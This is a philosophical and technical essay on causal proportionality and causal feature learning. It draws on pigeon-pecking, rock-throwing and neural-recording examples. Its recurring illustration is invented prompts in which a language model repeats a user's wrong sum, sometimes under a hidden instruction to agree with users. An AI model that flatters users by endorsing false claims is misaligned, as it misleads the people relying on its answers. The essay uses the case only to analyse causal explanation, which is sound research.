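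McDonnell raises the objection against two proposals that use strong proportionality to defend mental causation. In one, Christian List and Peter Menzies say that F causes G if and only if G would be present if F were present, and absent if F were absent. On their reading, the first condition can fail even when F and G are both actually present. Red therefore fails as a cause of Alice's pecking, since a red chip might have been crimson. List and Menzies defend this account as independently plausible and appeal to Woodward's interventionism for support. McDonnell replies that interventionism does not support it, because Woodward's original account never made proportionality a condition of causation and he later disowned the idea. On Woodward's definition, scarlet and red both cause Sophie's peck, because some intervention on either would change whether she pecks.

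McDonnell also argues that the strong version erases distinctions that a theory of causation ought to explain. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's arrives later and flies through the empty frame. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw caused the breakage and Billy's did not. But "someone threw a rock" is weaker than "Suzy threw a rock", and if someone other than Suzy had thrown without her, Billy's rock would have broken the window, so Suzy's throw is not required. The only proportional cause is that someone threw a rock, which does not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. This is worse than the case of the picture and the hook, where the approved description at least seems like an improvement.

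### Limiting the alternatives

McDonald defends the strong version by arguing that such objections tacitly change the range of possibilities under discussion. Someone who says that drinking hemlock killed Socrates normally has in mind that he might not have drunk it, and is not considering other poisons or other ways of taking hemlock. Within that range, drinking hemlock and not drinking it meet her requirement that a variable's values be exhaustive, and switching from either one to the other changes whether he dies, so the claim is proportional. The critic makes it look disproportionate by adding a possibility the speaker had left out, such as Socrates eating hemlock leaves.

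Critics including McDonnell deny that ordinary claims depend on context in this way. They point out that people agree firmly about Socrates even though nobody has told them what the alternatives were. McDonald answers that people fill in the gaps as they do in any conversation, following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that speakers should be relevant and say as much as the purpose requires. A listener who hears only about hemlock assumes that hemlock is the relevant poison. This is a reasonable explanation of why people agree, but it does not show that their assumptions affect whether the claim is true, rather than just how natural it sounds.

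Another reply develops a suggestion in Yablo's 1992 paper. He noticed that his test becomes more demanding as it covers more events, and suggested that context might determine which events it covers. One can build this into the definitions by making them relative to a domain D of events. An event x is required for e relative to D if e would not have occurred had any weaker event *in D* occurred without x, and "enough" changes in the same way for stronger events. Causation is then also relative to D. If D contains the picture's weighing 32 pounds but not its weighing more than 20, nothing in D screens off the 32 pounds, and the ordinary claim is true.

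The two replies can give different results. Suppose the speaker knows that a 25-pound picture was also waiting to go up on that hook. McDonald includes this possibility in the range under discussion, so "it fell because it weighed 32 pounds" fails. On the domain view the claim can still be true, provided that the description "more than 20 pounds" is not among those being considered. The domain view accepts more of what people ordinarily say, but a claim can satisfy it merely because a competing description was left out.

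Relativizing proportionality to a domain D also helps with Suzy's throw, if D leaves out "someone threw a rock". But Billy's throw then passes the test too, because nothing weaker in D screens it off. Proportionality therefore doesn't distinguish the two throws, and some other part of the theory has to explain why Billy's rock broke nothing. This isn't a defect, because proportionality was only meant to be a necessary condition.

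### Enough, but not required

*Halfway Proportionality* (Vaassen 2022) suggests keeping the condition that a cause be enough for its effect and dropping the condition that it be required. In its example, Dougie wears a hat every weekday and boots only on Fridays. One Friday he checks the calendar and puts on both. It seems true that the calendar's showing "Friday" caused him to wear the hat, although "Friday" was not required for that, and also true that its showing a weekday did. But it seems false that its showing a weekday caused him to wear the boots, since on a Tuesday he would have worn shoes. So a cause apparently can include more detail than its effect requires, but it can't leave out detail that the effect depends on.

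A practical argument supports treating the two halves of the criterion differently. Someone told that the model went wrong because "the user mentioned a sum" will expect a rate of 0.8 on prompt 8, where the actual rate is 0.1. Someone told that it went wrong because "a polite professor stated it as her own belief" will predict correctly for every prompt that fits the description. The extra detail misleads them only if they infer that a rude student would have got a better answer.

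The requirement that a cause be enough for its effect also has counterexamples. Suppose Billy promises to water Suzy's flowers but doesn't, and they die because nobody else waters them. Most people would say that his failure caused their death. But his failure was not enough, because the flowers would have lived if a neighbor had watered them. Similarly, a company's hidden instruction to check all arithmetic might hold the rate down to 0.1 even when the user endorses the sum, in which case the endorsement is not enough by itself. One could keep adding such conditions to the cause until it described the whole situation. Vaassen prevents this by admitting only reasonably natural candidates, which rules out a contrived conjunction like "the calendar said Friday and there was a hat in the apartment".

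Experimenters can use a simpler remedy: hold the background circumstances fixed and state them, as interventionists already do when they define the size of an effect. If the absence of hidden instructions is part of that fixed background, the user's endorsement is again enough, and no theory of naturalness is needed. This does not settle whether Billy's neglect caused the flowers' death, but an experimenter, unlike the neighbors, can usually say what was held constant.

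"Required" is harder to defend as a condition on causes, because new alternatives can always be added. Suppose the example has a ninth prompt, in which the user says that a reference work gives the wrong sum, and the model repeats that sum at a rate of 0.8. Shapira and colleagues' results on credible sources make this realistic. "The user's own belief or a reference work" is now a weaker description that screens off the user's own belief. Under strong proportionality applied to all nine prompts, the user's endorsement no longer counts as a cause of the high rate in prompt 1, although neither the model nor prompt 1 has changed.

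It is more sensible to say that the endorsement was a cause all along and that the researcher now has a better explanation, which also covers the ninth prompt. How much better it is depends on what the two sources have in common. If "credible" just means "a source whose sums the model repeats", then saying that the model repeated the sum because its source was credible explains nothing. If the researcher can identify credible sources in some other way, such as by their stated record of accuracy, she can test the broader description on a tenth prompt.

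## Grouping inputs by their effects on the model

Yablo's test and Woodward's criteria choose among candidate variables that someone has already proposed. Causal feature learning instead builds the cause variable from the system's responses. The researcher describes the inputs as finely as possible, records what each one does to the system, and groups inputs that have the same effect. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed the method, starting with images, where a single pixel rarely explains what a viewer does.

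### The causal partition

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, treat two images as causally equivalent if showing either one gives the viewer's behavior the same probability. More generally, take a set of microstates and an outcome variable Y. Two microstates x₁ and x₂ belong to the same group if and only if, for every value y of Y,

P(Y = y | do(x₁)) = P(Y = y | do(x₂))

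Every microstate then falls into exactly one group. This grouping is the causal partition, and the cause variable has one value for each group.

For the eight prompts, Y is whether the model repeats the wrong sum. The rate is 0.8 for each of prompts 1 to 4 and 0.1 for each of prompts 5 to 8, so the causal partition has two groups. In one group the user states the sum as their own belief, and in the other the user reports somebody else's. The calculation uses only the rates, and the researcher reads the prompts and names the groups afterwards.

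There are 4,140 ways to divide eight prompts into groups. In 225 of them, all the prompts in each group have the same rate. These combine any of the 15 ways to divide prompts 1 to 4 with any of the 15 ways to divide prompts 5 to 8. The causal partition is the coarsest of the 225. The other 224 split at least one of its groups, for example by separating professors from other users, and predict the rates no better.

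### Yablo's criterion in terms of probabilities

Choosing the coarsest grouping that still predicts the effect is much like applying Yablo's criterion. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* shows that the two agree once Yablo's definitions are restated in terms of probabilities under intervention.

A value of a coarse variable, C = c, covers a set of microstates, and a researcher who sets C to c could produce any of them. The paper therefore treats P(e | do(C = c)) as a set, containing the probability of e under each microstate that c covers. The effect is determinate if that set has only one member. In the cholesterol case, a medium total gives the set {0.1, 0.8} in version A and {0.3} in version B. The definitions are then:

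- C = c screens off a more specific value C′ = c′ from e if and only if P(e | do(C′ = c′)) = P(e | do(C = c)).
- C = c is enough for e if and only if it screens off every more specific value from e.
- The variable C is enough for the outcome variable E if and only if each value of C is enough for each value of E.
- C is a proportional cause variable for E if and only if it is enough for E and no coarser version of it is.

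It follows that "enough for" and "has a determinate effect" mean the same thing here. If C = c is enough for e, it screens off every microstate it covers. Each microstate gives e one probability, so all of them must give the same one, and the set of probabilities has one member. Conversely, if the set has one member, any narrower selection of microstates gives e the same probability, so C = c screens off every more specific value. A proportional cause variable is thus the coarsest one whose values all have determinate effects, which is the causal partition.

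The new definitions are stricter than Yablo's in one way, because they apply to a whole variable and not just to the event that happened. "A polite professor stated it as her own belief" was enough for the high rate after prompt 1, but it fails as a yes-or-no variable. "Yes" is too specific because it covers only prompt 1, and "no" is too vague because it covers prompts 2 to 8, some with a rate of 0.8 and others with a rate of 0.1.

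The paper also avoids the trouble with the 32-pound picture, because it accepts only weak proportionality.

### Features that merely go with the behavior

The causal partition requires experiments. A researcher who has only records of inputs and their outcomes can instead group inputs x₁ and x₂ when P(Y = y | x₁) = P(Y = y | x₂) for every y. This grouping, which omits the do-operator, is the observational partition. An ordinary classifier learns this partition, which can differ from the causal one when something unrecorded affects both the input and the outcome.

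Chalupka and colleagues illustrate this with pictures that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. One hidden cause adds vertical bars and another adds horizontal bars. Each does so half the time, independently of the other. The behavior depends on the horizontal bar and on the first hidden cause, but not on the vertical bar. In his doctoral thesis, *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, Chalupka (2017) suggests reading the behavior as the firing of a neuron and the first hidden cause as a nearby tree. To use invented numbers, the neuron might fire at a rate of 0.1 by default, with a horizontal bar adding 0.5 and a tree adding 0.3, perhaps through its smell.

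| Bars in the picture | Tree nearby, in the records | Rate in the records | Rate when an experimenter chooses the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | Yes | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | No | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both | Yes | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Adding a vertical bar to a picture doesn't affect whether a tree is nearby. A tree is nearby half the time whatever picture the experimenter shows, so a picture without a horizontal bar gives a firing probability of (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.25, with or without a vertical bar. The observational partition has four groups and the causal partition has two. The vertical bar predicts firing well in the records, but changing it doesn't affect firing, just as moving the barometer needle doesn't affect the weather.

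When a researcher runs a language model on complete prompts she wrote, the two partitions coincide, because the prompt is everything the model receives. They can differ in logs that omit part of the input. Suppose a company uses the same model in two products with equal traffic. In the tutoring product, a hidden instruction tells the model to check arithmetic. The chat product has no such instruction. When users state a wrong sum as their own belief, the model repeats it 20 percent of the time in tutoring and 80 percent of the time in chat. Users say "please" in 80 percent of tutoring messages and 20 percent of chat messages.

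If a researcher sends both kinds of message to the two products at random, the rate is 0.5 with or without "please". But if the logs contain only the users' messages, the rate with "please" is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and without it 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so an analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that politeness makes the model more accurate.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the table of bars, grouping pictures by the records separates some that have the same effect, but never puts together two with different effects. Chalupka and colleagues proved in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that, for almost all systems of this kind, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. Merging observational groups, without splitting any, is therefore enough to produce the causal partition.

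"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a system whose probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being one. For example, suppose a tree adds a to the neuron's firing rate and a horizontal bar adds b. In the records, the rate is 0.1 + a for pictures with only a vertical bar and 0.1 + b for pictures with only a horizontal bar, so the two rates are equal only if a = b. If a and b are both 0.4, the two kinds of picture have the same recorded rate of 0.5 and are grouped together, although experiments would give 0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second. On a plane with a and b as its axes, these exceptions lie on a line, which has no area. The general proof shows similarly that an exception's probabilities must satisfy a polynomial equation that is not true everywhere, and the solutions of such an equation have no volume.

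The researchers later corrected an error in the theorem. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) gives the corrected version. It holds fixed both the causal partition and a "confounding partition", which groups two inputs together if they are equally likely under every state of the hidden cause. Among the systems that share both partitions, the exceptions again have measure zero.

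The theorem gives less protection in practice than it may seem to. If a is 0.40 and b is 0.41, the rates in the records are 0.50 and 0.51, and a researcher would need about 20,000 observations of each kind of picture for the difference to reach twice its standard error. With fewer, she would probably group the two kinds together. Real systems are also not random draws, and influences within them can largely cancel, as the two effects of exercise on body temperature do. Chalupka and colleagues note that the theorem is closely related to faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal inference that rules out such exact coincidences.

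Grouping inputs by how often the behavior occurs in the records can give the correct groups but the wrong rates. Chalupka and colleagues describe a case with only two possible pictures, all black and all white, and a hidden cause that affects both the picture and the behavior. Grouping by recorded rates and grouping by rates under intervention both separate the two pictures, but the recorded rates differ from the rates under intervention.

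The method also assumes that the behavior comes after the image and that the image does not represent it. A prompt in the middle of a conversation often contains the model's earlier replies. If the outcome is "the model repeated the wrong sum somewhere in the conversation", the repetition may already be in the input, in which case the method does not apply.

### From records to experiments on images

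The theorem saves experiments. A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and nobody could test them all. If the records contain four observational groups, four experiments are enough in principle. The procedure is as follows:

1. Use the records to estimate how likely the behavior is after each picture, and put pictures with the same probability into one observational group.
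2. Choose one picture from each group, show it to the system repeatedly, and measure the rate of the behavior.
3. Assign that rate to every picture in the group.
4. Train a neural network on these rates so that it can predict the effect of new pictures.
5. Take some pictures, choose a different target rate for each, and search for the most similar picture to which the network assigns that rate.
6. Show the altered pictures to the system, add its actual responses to the data, and repeat from step 4.

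Steps 5 and 6 check whether the network has learned the cause. If it has confused the vertical bar with the horizontal one, it will alter the wrong bar, and the system's response won't change as predicted. Looking for the most similar picture also helps keep the other features the same, but this is only a heuristic, and the procedure doesn't check whether they did stay the same.

Chalupka and colleagues ran two experiments. The first used simulated pictures with the two kinds of bar and random noise in about 3 percent of the pixels, and a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units. After the network had trained on the relabeled records alone, almost 40 percent of its alterations failed to change the behavior as intended. After twenty rounds, about 6 percent failed, and the network had learned to add and remove horizontal bars while ignoring vertical ones.

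In the second experiment, the behavior was a person's judgment of whether an image showed a particular handwritten digit. The researchers trained ten networks, one per digit, each on 5,000 images. In each round, every network altered 1,000 images to make them look like its digit or stop looking like it. Each round used 200 people from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. Five of them labeled each of the 10,000 altered images, and the researchers used the majority label. The networks made fewer errors as the rounds went on. They also made larger changes to the images, because turning a 9 into a 0, for example, means redrawing whole strokes.

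Both experiments show that the procedure works when people already know the answer. The researchers had built the bars into the simulation, and people know what a 7 looks like. Chalupka's thesis comes closer to discovery by applying related algorithms to maps of wind strength and sea surface temperature over the Pacific. The algorithms had no prior information about El Niño, a period of unusually warm water, but they grouped the temperature maps into patterns that included it and linked it to westerly winds, as climate scientists do. Because the data were observational, this link was only a causal hypothesis.

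### Grouping outcomes as well

In the image experiments, the researcher decided in advance what counted as the behavior. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) drops this requirement and constructs the cause and effect variables together. It groups two inputs if each detailed outcome has the same probability under both, and it groups two outcomes j₁ and j₂ if P(j₁ | do(i)) = P(j₂ | do(i)) for every input i.

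Chalupka's thesis describes a hypothetical study of how the color of a person's surroundings affects the electrical conductance of their skin. Red hues make above-average readings more likely, but all readings on the same side of the average are equally probable, whatever the hue. Once we know whether a reading is above average, its exact value therefore adds no information about the hue. The readings can be grouped into two outcomes, above and below average, and the hues into two causes, red and not red.

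The 2016 paper tests the idea on simulated recordings of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a single pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same half fire in a 30-hertz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other half fire in their own rhythm with probability 0.5, regardless of the picture. The researchers generated 10,000 pictures, 2,500 of each kind, with one recording for each. They then estimated the probability of every recording given every picture and put the results in a table with a row for each picture and a column for each recording. The algorithm groups rows with similar probabilities and does the same for columns. It deliberately starts with too many groups and then merges those with similar effects or similar causes.

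The method recovered four causes (one bar, the other bar, both or neither) and four effects (pulse, rhythm, both or neither). Grouping the recordings by how similar they look would have divided them by the irrelevant rhythm in the other neurons.

A researcher could use the same method to choose behavior categories for a language model. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model ever gives only three replies to the eight prompts:

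| Prompts | "Yes, 45." | "Close! It's 43." | "Wrong. 43." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own belief, with "please" (1 and 3) | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Own belief, without "please" (2 and 4) | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Someone else's belief, with "please" (5 and 7) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Someone else's belief, without "please" (6 and 8) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the researcher keeps all three replies separate, the causal partition of the prompts has four groups, because "please" affects how the model corrects the user. If she merges the two corrections into one category, the prompts again form two groups, which differ only in whose belief it is. If she instead counts "Yes, 45." and "Close! It's 43." as "friendly" replies, their combined rates are 0.95, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3, so the prompts stay in four groups. Only some ways of merging outcomes therefore produce a coarser causal partition.

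Chalupka and colleagues call such a simplified pair a subsidiary cause and effect. They require that the cause have a determinate effect on the simplified outcome and that its different values have different effects. By this standard, vertical bars do not cause pulses. A picture with only a vertical bar gives a pulse with probability 0 and one with both bars gives a pulse with probability 0.8, so adding a vertical bar has no determinate effect on pulses. They also note that almost no systems have subsidiary variables. Finding some is therefore strong evidence of separate mechanisms, such as one that determines whether the model repeats the sum and another that sets its tone.

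This makes "repeats the sum or corrects it" a better behavior category than "friendly or unfriendly" if the aim is a simple causal account. Tone is no less important, though, and a company that wants to know when its model is rude to customers needs the more complicated causal explanation.

The definition for outcomes also seems too strict for choosing categories. Suppose the model agrees in two ways, "You're right, it's 45" and "Correct, 45", and always gives the first reply three times as often as the second. Their rates might be 0.6 and 0.2 when the user holds the belief, and 0.075 and 0.025 otherwise. The definition puts the replies in separate groups because their rates differ. But both are eight times as likely when the user holds the belief, so we can't learn anything about the prompt from which of the two the model gives. It would be better to group replies whose rates rise and fall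 in the same proportion.

### What the researcher still has to supply

The procedure needs a set of inputs, an outcome and enough samples, and the researcher's choices affect each of them.

The partition covers only the inputs in the set. Adding inputs never separates two that were already together, because their grouping depends only on their own effects, but it can change what the members of a group have in common. For example, the ninth prompt from earlier, about the reference work, would join prompts 1 to 4. "Own belief" would then no longer be an accurate name for the group, and the partition doesn't provide a new one. The partition also depends on background conditions. If a hidden instruction to check arithmetic held every rate at 0.1, all nine prompts would form a single group, which would suggest that nothing in them matters.

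The outcome matters even more, because a different outcome can give a different partition of the same inputs. Chalupka's thesis concludes that there is no single correct set of variables for describing the world. For example, human vision tracks faces, while an insect may have more use for brightness, edges and motion. After choosing an outcome, a researcher may still have to decide how finely to record it. The original method requires discrete outcomes, so Huang and colleagues divide continuous ones into intervals. Suppose a researcher scores each reply from 0 to 100 for agreement with the user and makes a single cut at 50. A prompt whose replies always score 60 and one whose replies always score 90 then belong to the same group, but a second cut at 75 would separate them.

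Finally, the definition requires equal probabilities, but experiments give only estimates. If two prompts both have a true rate of 0.8 and the researcher runs each 100 times, she will get exactly the same count only about 7 percent of the time. If she applied the definition literally to her estimates, she would probably split "own belief" into several groups, so she has to decide how large a difference to ignore. In the neuron simulation, Chalupka and colleagues merged groups whose probabilities differed by less than a threshold, and they suggest doing this last step by hand in practice.

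More data would not always help, because nearly every prompt may have a slightly different effect on a real language model. The exact causal partition would then put nearly every prompt in its own group. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and propose grouping inputs that have approximately the same effect.

Nobody appears to have published an application of causal feature learning to a language model's prompts in 2025 or 2026. Huang and colleagues apply it to social science data, including a job-training program and voting. The closest work on language models, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), cites causal feature learning as a similar idea but groups inputs by the effects of swapping parts of the network's internal state between them. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) defines the effect of a prompt on a whole set of possible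 outputs, such as all texts on a certain topic. In its example, though, the researcher specifies the set of prompts, such as all those that ask for political text, rather than deriving it from the model's responses.

The main obstacle to grouping prompts by their effects is probably choosing a measure of similarity, rather than the amount of computation. Running 10,000 prompts 100 times each would take a million replies, and the neuron simulation used only one recording per picture. Its algorithm assumes that similar inputs have similar effects, so it can pool information from neighboring pictures. That assumption is much less safe for text. Changing "17 + 26 = 45" to "17 + 26 = 43" alters one character but makes a false statement true, so a model that repeats the sum no longer makes a mistake. To pool information across prompts, a researcher would need a measure of similarity that separates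 these two but ignores differences that don't matter to the model, and she would have to choose it before knowing which differences those are.

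## Explanations that are too specific or too abstract

The causal partition is the best grouping of one fixed set of inputs, but people explaining the same reply often have different sets in mind. One person may compare only two prompts, while another also considers hidden instructions the company might have added. *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) revised the version of proportionality that Woodward proposed in 2010 for ranking causal explanations of any kind. Critics had argued that the 2010 version accepts needlessly specific explanations, and that the obvious fix makes it favor nearly empty ones.

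### Woodward's principle P

The 2010 version, which Woodward calls P, describes an ideal that a causal claim can approach more or less closely. It has two clauses:

- (a) The claim should give accurate information, explicitly or implicitly, about the conditions under which the effect would take each of its values.
- (b) It should give only that information, so the cause variable should not have alternative values that make no difference to the effect.

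Franklin-Hall sums this up as a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect.

Suppose Sophie, the pigeon who pecks at anything red and nothing else, pecks at a scarlet chip. The variable "red or not red" satisfies both clauses. Whether "scarlet" does depends on which alternatives to scarlet the speaker has in mind, and Blanchard considers three possibilities:

- *Scarlet or any other color.* This implies that a crimson chip would not have made her peck, which is false, so it violates clause (a).
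- *Each shade separately.* A variable with one value per shade, together with a rule for which shades make her peck, gives only true predictions. But it separates scarlet from crimson, a difference that doesn't affect her, so it violates clause (b).
- *Scarlet or cyan.* She pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so the values match one to one and both clauses hold.

A comparison like "scarlet or cyan" is also possible with the eight prompts. Someone might explain the high rate after prompt 1 by saying that a polite professor stated her own belief, but compare it only with prompt 8, in which an ordinary user passes on someone else's belief without saying "please". Both clauses hold for that comparison.

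Woodward thinks the claim that scarlet caused the peck, on the first reading, may be only incomplete, not false. A causal claim is false if it asserts a dependence that does not exist, and incomplete if it leaves out one that does. On his minimal definition, the claim means only that some change of color would have stopped Sophie. This is true, but it omits that she would also have pecked at crimson. If the claim means that every change of color would have stopped her, it is false. Woodward considers neither meaning more correct, and red gives the better explanation on both.

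### Comparing only two cases

Franklin-Hall's counterexample is the variable "scarlet or cyan". It satisfies P as well as "red or not red" does, so P gives no reason to prefer red. She argues that such a variable can be constructed for any event that has a causal explanation, by pairing a description of what led up to the event, however detailed, with an equally detailed alternative that would have changed the outcome. For example, if a pigeon pecks whenever a mass of at least 20 grams sits on its back, then "30 grams rather than 10 grams" satisfies P, and so does "at least 20 grams rather than less".

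Pairing any of prompts 1 to 4 with any of prompts 5 to 8 gives 16 two-valued variables, all of which satisfy P. Suppose an engineer wants to lower the rate but knows only how prompt 1 compares with prompt 8. She knows that one complete rewrite works, but it changes the title, the "please" and the owner of the belief all at once. If she decided the title was the problem and deleted it from every message, the rate would stay at 0.8.

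Blanchard replies that the explanation in terms of red contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan explanation and more. A cyan chip is not red, so "red rather than not red" implies that a cyan chip would have prevented the peck. It also implies that a chip of any other non-red color, such as blue or green, would have prevented it, and that a different shade of red would have made no difference.

He turns this into a principle called Exhaustivity. Other things being equal, one explanation is better than another if it correctly gives the outcome for every case the other covers and also for some *alternatives* to those cases, meaning cases that exclude them. A blue chip can't also be scarlet or cyan, so covering blue counts in favor of the explanation that cites red.

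*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* proves in general that determinate causes "sink down": if X is a determinate cause of Y, so is every refinement of X. X is a determinate cause of Y if every value of X has a determinate effect on Y and at least two values have different effects. A variable X′ refines X if each value of X′ guarantees some value of X, and each value of X is guaranteed by some value of X′. For example, "scarlet or cyan" refines "red or not red", because scarlet guarantees red and cyan guarantees not red.

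1. Take any value x′ of X′. It guarantees some value x of X, so every microstate that x′ covers is also one that x covers. All of these give Y the same distribution, so x′ has a determinate effect, and it is the same effect that x has.
2. Since X is a determinate cause, it has two values x₁ and x₂ with different effects. Some value x₁′ of X′ guarantees x₁, and some value x₂′ guarantees x₂. By step 1, x₁′ has the effect of x₁ and x₂′ has the effect of x₂, so their effects differ. X′ therefore makes a difference to Y.

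The converse is false. Alice the pigeon pecks only at scarlet, so "scarlet or cyan" is a determinate cause of her pecking too, but "red or not red" is not, because she pecks at some red chips and ignores others. Someone who knows only how a pigeon responds to scarlet and cyan chips can't tell whether it is Sophie or Alice.

Even for eight prompts, the general explanation gives much more information than the specific one. "The rate is 0.8 when the user states their own belief and 0.1 when they report someone else's" determines all eight rates. "The rate is 0.8 for prompt 1 and 0.1 for prompt 8" leaves six rates open. If each of those could be either 0.8 or 0.1, there would be 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, including those of a model that responds only to the title and a model that responds only to "please".

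Woodward accepts that P fails here and replaces it with a principle he calls P*. When several causal claims about the same effect all meet the minimal interventionist condition, we should prefer, other things being equal, the one that more fully represents how the effect depends on its causes. P can be applied to a single claim, but P* compares claims that use different variables. "Scarlet or cyan" fully represents the difference between its own two values, but "red or not red" is preferable under P* because it represents dependencies that "scarlet or cyan" leaves out.

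### Lumping all the causes together

Franklin-Hall argues that if covering more cases makes an explanation better, then red isn't the best cause either. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. We can define a variable that is "yes" if the chip is red or any of these other things happens, and "no" otherwise. This variable matches pecking one to one and covers ways of producing a peck that "red or not red" ignores, so by this standard citing it should give a better explanation than citing red.

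This difficulty is general because almost any event could have come about in several ways. An ecologist might explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. By the same reasoning, she should instead cite a broader variable that covers foxes, floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that collapse the warrens. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this abstract suffer from "explanatory hypoxia" because they hardly specify what actually happened.

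Simple repairs don't work. We could keep red and make its alternative "no red chip", but that value would cover both a tickled pigeon and one left alone. We could also demand that the relation stay stable as background conditions change, but Franklin-Hall answers that the conditions can go into the variable, as in "a red chip in good light, or food and moving air to carry its smell, or ...". Lengthening the list makes the relation more stable. She concludes that interventionists need some further limit on variables. It could come from metaphysics, if only "natural" properties may appear in explanations, or from human interests and practices.

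The problem arises for language models too. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model repeats a wrong sum 80 percent of the time when at least one of three conditions holds: the user states the sum as their own belief, the system prompt (the company's hidden instructions) tells the model to agree with users, or the prompt opens with sample conversations in which an assistant agrees with a user. Otherwise, it repeats the sum 10 percent of the time. Seven of the eight possible combinations of these conditions have the same rate, so the causal partition puts them in one group. Causal feature learning would therefore produce the kind of lumped variable that Franklin-Hall objects to.

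The sink-down theorem doesn't help here. "Own belief or someone else's" does not refine the lumped variable, because a message that reports someone else's belief may still come with an order to agree. Nor is "own belief or someone else's" a determinate cause across all eight combinations, since "someone else's" covers rates of 0.1 and 0.8. The lumped variable is the coarsest one with determinate effects. The theorem also implies that the claim about the lumped variable is more informative than "when there is no order and there are no examples, the user's own belief raises the rate", because the variable in that second claim refines the lumped one. If causal claims are ranked by how much they imply about other causal claims, the claim about the lumped variable ranks higher, as Franklin-Hall feared.

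A researcher could avoid this by considering only prompts without orders or examples, where the two variables coincide. But the researcher has to impose that limit, since neither the theorem nor the definition of a proportional cause includes it.

Lumping different causes into one variable would be less tempting with a real model than with Sophie the pigeon. Sophie either pecks or does not, so quite different causes can have exactly the same result. In a model, an order from the company, a user's opinion and a few sample conversations would probably produce the behavior at three different rates, perhaps 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and the causal partition would then put them in separate groups. A researcher who ignores small differences in rates could still lump them together.

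### Which interventions would have worked

Blanchard's answer to the lumped variable starts from the interventionist view that an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Nobody had tickled or fed the pigeon, so changing only the chip's color to blue would have prevented the peck. The explanation that cites red contains this information, but the one that cites the lumped variable doesn't, because it leaves open the possibility that the pigeon pecked because somebody tickled it. In that case, a blue chip would have changed nothing.

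An intervention on the lumped variable would have to control whether anyone tickles or feeds the pigeon as well as the color of the chip, so making the chip blue is not enough. Unlike the explanation in terms of red, the lumped explanation therefore does not contain everything that its more specific rival does, and exhaustivity gives no reason to prefer it. Tickling is not an alternative to red in the way that blue is an alternative to scarlet, because a pigeon can be shown a red chip and tickled at the same time.

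Exhaustivity doesn't count against the lumped variable either, so Blanchard adds a principle called Specificity. Suppose one explanation cites a single factor and another cites "this factor or one of those". The first explanation is better, other things being equal, if changing the single factor would have changed the outcome and changing any of the others would not have. In the pecking example, the vaguer explanation wrongly suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the peck.

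This principle does not favor scarlet over red. Someone who knows only that the chip was red still knows that making it blue would have stopped the peck, whatever shade of red it was. They would not know which change would have worked if they knew only that the lumped variable had the value "yes".

In the example of the three features, suppose an engineer investigating one bad reply learns only that at least one of the three was present. Seven combinations fit that description. Rewording the user's message as someone else's belief lowers the rate in only one of them, where the user's own belief was the only feature present. In the four combinations with two or more features, removing any single feature leaves the rate at 0.8.

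Those four are cases of overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough to produce the outcome. They complicate Blanchard's principle, because if the user's belief and the order to agree are both present, changing the belief alone does not change the outcome. He therefore also counts a factor if changing it would have changed the outcome in suitable circumstances that did not hold, such as the absence of the order. This correctly keeps the user's belief as a cause, but an engineer who acts on it must also remove the order.

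Blanchard limits his claim to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of all the ways it can happen is a good answer. Similarly, an engineer writing tests before a model's release would want the full list of features that make it repeat wrong sums, but an engineer diagnosing a particular conversation needs to know which of those features was present.

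### Three variables instead of one

Woodward bases his reply to Franklin-Hall on the point that a list of causes need not be a single variable. "A red chip, or tickling, or stimulation causes pecking" can mean that three variables each cause pecking, or that one variable does, with a complicated "yes" value that covers any of the three. Woodward thinks only the second reading deserves her criticism.

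His test is whether the values can occur in any combination. A cannonball can't have a mass of 10 kg and 20 kg at once, so these are two values of one variable. A chip can be red or not whether or not somebody tickles the pigeon, so color and tickling are distinct variables. Franklin-Hall assumes they are distinct when she says that the causes work through different pathways.

Different pathways can fail separately. A blindfold stops the pigeon from responding to red but not to tickling. We can represent this with three variables by deleting only the causal link from color to pecking, but we can't represent it with one lumped variable. The lumped variable also no longer has a determinate effect, because a blindfolded pigeon will peck in response to some of the things that "yes" covers but not others. By the standard of P*, the three-variable account is better because it represents more of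 what pecking depends on.

An engineer could instruct a model to "Disregard users' opinions about arithmetic." If that lowered the rate for users who state their own belief from 0.8 to 0.1 but didn't change the effect of the sample conversations, she would have to treat stated beliefs and sample conversations as separate causes, even though they had the same effect before.

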